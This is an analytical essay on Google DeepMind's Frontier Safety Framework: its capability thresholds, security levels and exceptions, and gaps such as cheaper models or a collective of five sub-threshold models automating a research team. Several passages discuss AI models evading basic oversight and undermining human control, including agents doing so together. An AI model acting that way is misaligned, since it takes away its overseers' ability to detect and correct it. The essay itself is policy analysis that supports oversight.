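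Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third leading AI company to adopt such a policy. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of present-day models. In the second version, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each dangerous ability, with particularly high levels for AI research, and began to address AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. The third version, published in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also described a risk assessment that goes beyond individual tests.

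Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described the same main features in late September, which suggests that version 3.1 was still in force then.

Google has revised the framework every seven to nine months. At the June report's rate of tenfold a year, effective compute grows about four- or fivefold between versions.

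Such policies are now common. METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share the idea of capability thresholds, beyond which a model could pose severe risks and needs new safeguards.

### What happens when a model reaches a level

Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google calls this minimum a critical capability level (CCL). Version 3.1 of the framework added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which work similarly for harm that is significant but not severe.

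Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs early-warning evaluations to see how close the model is to each level. A bare model may do worse than a product built on it, so testers also give it supporting software and extra computing time. For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether abilities have improved enough to justify another full assessment.

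Each CCL has an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it can reach the CCL itself. When a model reaches the threshold, Google studies it more closely and draws up a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may consist of resetting the threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change what triggers its own review.

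A model that reaches a critical capability level needs two kinds of protection. Security measures prevent anyone from stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could remove the model's safeguards. Deployment measures limit what the model does in use, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its activity or restricting its access to other systems. Google's staff must also write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before release.

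For misuse, Google requires deployment measures only when it releases a model to outsiders. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside the company, because a model could do harm there without reaching a customer. It doesn't require them for further development of the model, though the security requirements still apply.

The Frontier Safety Framework allows exceptions that matter when companies are racing. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if its protection matches what other developers give to similar models. When it assesses misuse, it may consider whether a rival's model with the same abilities is already public and poorly protected, because one more such model would add little risk. Each company's decision could then be defensible on its own, while the least careful developer lowered the standard for all. Google DeepMind recognizes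 part of this problem and writes that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

### The levels that bear on superintelligence

Four levels matter most for the move from AGI to ASI. "ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | It "has been used to accelerate AI development", and as a result AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Level 3 |
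| ML R&D automation 1 | It can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, with "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Decided case by case |
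| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, so that additional harm on a severe scale is a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |

The security levels come from a RAND scale on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+, which supplements level 2 with measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team to defend against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Level 3 may also prevent any employee from getting access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data center that houses them.

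Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* explains why AI research has two levels, acceleration and automation. The two would probably appear together, but either could increase some risks by itself. For example, an AI that made human researchers five times as productive would accelerate progress without fully automating any team. If an AI instead replaced a team at the same speed and cost, the pace would stay the same, but fewer people would be able to notice if something went wrong.

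The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the danger of progress so fast that it "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance". Genewein sees the same danger in recursive self-improvement. The framework also lists structural risks among the harms that AI research could make worse, although the 2025 safety paper mostly sets them aside. The essay and the framework therefore differ less on the speed of AI research than on most other subjects.

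The acceleration level is hard to apply because it has no numerical threshold. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of speed, but Google doesn't define "substantially" or specify which period counts as historical. If progress sped up by 20% a year and evaluators always compared it with the year before, they might never call the change substantial, even though progress would be about 2.5 times as fast after five years.

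The stealth level is vague too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, calls it arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer welcomes the earlier warning that tracked levels provide. The reviewer's main criticisms are about accountability. Google says it may involve outside experts, but doesn't say when it would, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

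The manipulation level is narrower than its name suggests, because it belongs to the misuse part of the framework and concerns people who use a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. Genewein and colleagues describe persuasion cascades, in which agents change each other's minds. These could start without a malicious user or an unusually persuasive model.

### What the latest Gemini reports found

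Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Based on these findings, Argon had reached neither of the critical levels for AI research.

"End-to-end" refers to the whole process of improving an AI. If AI made half of the work five times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the whole process would take 60% as long, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. That would fall short of Anthropic's threshold, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it would count as substantial under Google's.

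Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describes Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October, as the company's strongest model and emphasizes its ability to work on long tasks. Automated research needs that ability, so the findings for Argon may not hold for Carbon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, where the company publishes short summaries of its models and their evaluations, still had no entry for Carbon on 23 November. Google may have run the tests on Carbon, but the public had less evidence about it than about Argon.

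A month after the Carbon announcement, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Gemini's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Both statements could be true if AI now does many research tasks but the work people still do limits the overall pace, or if the change came after the Argon assessment. But a company that tells investors and customers that AI is speeding up its research should publish an estimate of the speedup, because its safety policy depends on how large it is.

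### One model, or everything running at once

Under the framework, Google asks whether a particular model can do something dangerous, and must act if the model can. Genewein asks instead how far AI as a whole might advance as computing power grows, agents work together and companies compete. He wants better ways to measure that progress, but press accounts of the essay mention no point at which anyone would have to act.

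When a model becomes cheaper, people use it more, and it can do more harm even if its abilities stay the same. A laboratory test would not show the difference. The framework partly accounts for this, because Google defines its misuse levels in terms of expected harm, considers how widely it will deploy a model, and may revise its assessment after release. But Google reassesses mainly when a model's abilities improve, so a drop in price alone might not prompt a new assessment.

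Prices matter even more directly for the automation level, whose definition includes the cost of the work. An AI that could do everything a research team does, but for $50 million a year instead of the team's $5 million, would not have reached the level. If its cost fell fourfold a year, it would match the team's in about 20 months. If only better hardware made it cheaper, at the June report's 1.5× a year, that would take between five and six years. In either case the AI would reach the level without gaining new abilities, so a test for new abilities might miss it.

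The first version of the framework was closer to the essay in one respect, because Google then aimed to test a model again each time its effective compute grew sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, tests would be due about every nine months, and at a hundredfold a year, about every five months. Tests would automatically become more frequent as progress sped up. Version 3.1 relies more on judgment. Google may test more often, but only once someone notices that the rate of progress makes its safety margin too small.

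The framework also deals with competition mostly indirectly. A company that followed every rule would know what its own models could do, but it could still be part of a race that no one controlled. Google asks the rest of the field to adopt strong security for models that can automate research. It also aims to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but neither step requires rivals to slow down.

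### A research team made of models below every level

The two approaches differ most clearly when no single model is dangerous enough to trigger a response. Suppose Google has five specialized models. One proposes experiments, another writes code, a third manages training runs, a fourth analyzes results and the fifth looks for mistakes. Each is poor at the other four jobs, and none has reached any tracked or critical level. Two hundred agents running on these models can together do all the work of a ten-person team that improves Gemini, at about the same cost.

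The automation level may not apply to this team, because its definition concerns what a model can do, and none of these models can do the team's work alone. However, Google elsewhere describes critical levels as applying to "frontier AI models or systems", and its testers try to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. If all 200 agents were copies of one model, the testers could run them as a team and would have good reason to count the result as something the model can do. With five different models, they would have to treat four as supporting software for the fifth, which the framework allows but doesn't clearly require.

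Another difficulty is that "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. The second reading seems more natural, and under it a collective that replaced only one team would still be below the level.

The acceleration level fits better because it depends on results. All five models would have been used to speed up AI development, and it wouldn't matter how they divided the work. Google also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and may use evidence about its own research progress to judge whether it has reached the level.

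But automating one team might barely affect the company's overall progress. Suppose Google has 100 equally productive teams, and the collective replaces one of them and triples its output. Total output rises by 2%, too little to count as substantial. If Google then used the same collective to replace 20 teams, output would be 40% higher than at the start. Google could shift computing power to the collective within hours, so the effect might grow very quickly from too small to matter to large enough to require new security, although waiting for experiments would probably slow the change.

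The current framework therefore only partly covers this collective. It would clearly apply once the agents had substantially accelerated progress, and probably earlier if they were all copies of one model. It doesn't clearly apply when different models first replace a team, which is when Google would have the most time to prepare. Even if the agents could evade oversight by working together, the stealth level wouldn't apply, because none of the five models has reached it on its own.

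Google's practice may be better than the wording of its levels. The Argon report assesses individual levels, but it also contains a "holistic assessment" of the risks from AI research, which looks at how much of that research AI has automated. An assessment like that could detect the five-model team. But Google's strongest commitments are tied to the levels, and a worrying result in the broader assessment doesn't automatically trigger them.

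If the five models belonged to five companies and a sixth company hired them through a market, each developer could test its own model and correctly find it below every level. The sixth company might have no safety policy. When Google assesses its own research levels, it assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. That may be true of any single rival, but a market could combine abilities that Google had never tested together. Only a rule for whoever assembles the collective, or for the market itself, would cover this case.

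Security becomes harder too. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for acceleration, rather than a stricter level, partly because a thief who stole one model would get only part of the system. This is a fair argument when the rest of the system is hard to reproduce. But if the other four models were for sale and the instructions connecting them fit into a few files, stealing the missing model could be enough to reproduce the whole system.

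### Acting on a continuous measure

The best argument for thresholds is that a company can commit to them before it knows what a delay would cost. When progress is continuous, each new model is only a little more capable than the last, and the company always has a commercial reason to release one more. A threshold gives employees, regulators and journalists something specific to ask about. Google would find it much harder to explain ignoring a threshold in its own policy than failing to act on a trend described in an essay.

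Thresholds work less well when they are vague, as the acceleration level is, or applied to the wrong thing, as the automation level is in the case of the five models. A company could also train several models that each stay just below a level and then combine them, though there is no evidence that Google has done so.

A continuous account makes it easier to see combined effects, falling prices and the influence of competitors. It would treat the 200 agents as one source of research labor, whichever models they ran on. But someone who only tracks the total can always put off acting until the next data point. Genewein and colleagues want to measure progress partly so that people can prepare, which requires some kind of deadline.

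The two approaches could work together if developers attached duties to continuous measures. For example, Google could publish a quarterly estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, and commit to level 3 security at 1.5 times the earlier rate and level 4 at three times. It could also require a full assessment before any group of agents took over a research team's work, even if every model in the group had passed its own tests. These numbers are invented, but rules like these would have applied to the five-model team when it replaced its first group of people.

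Measurement would still be a serious problem. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic includes values both above and below that company's threshold. A rule based on the top of the range would have required the company to act, while one based on the bottom would have allowed it to carry on for some time. A company that adopts a numerical threshold should therefore decide which end of the range counts before it has a valuable model waiting for release.
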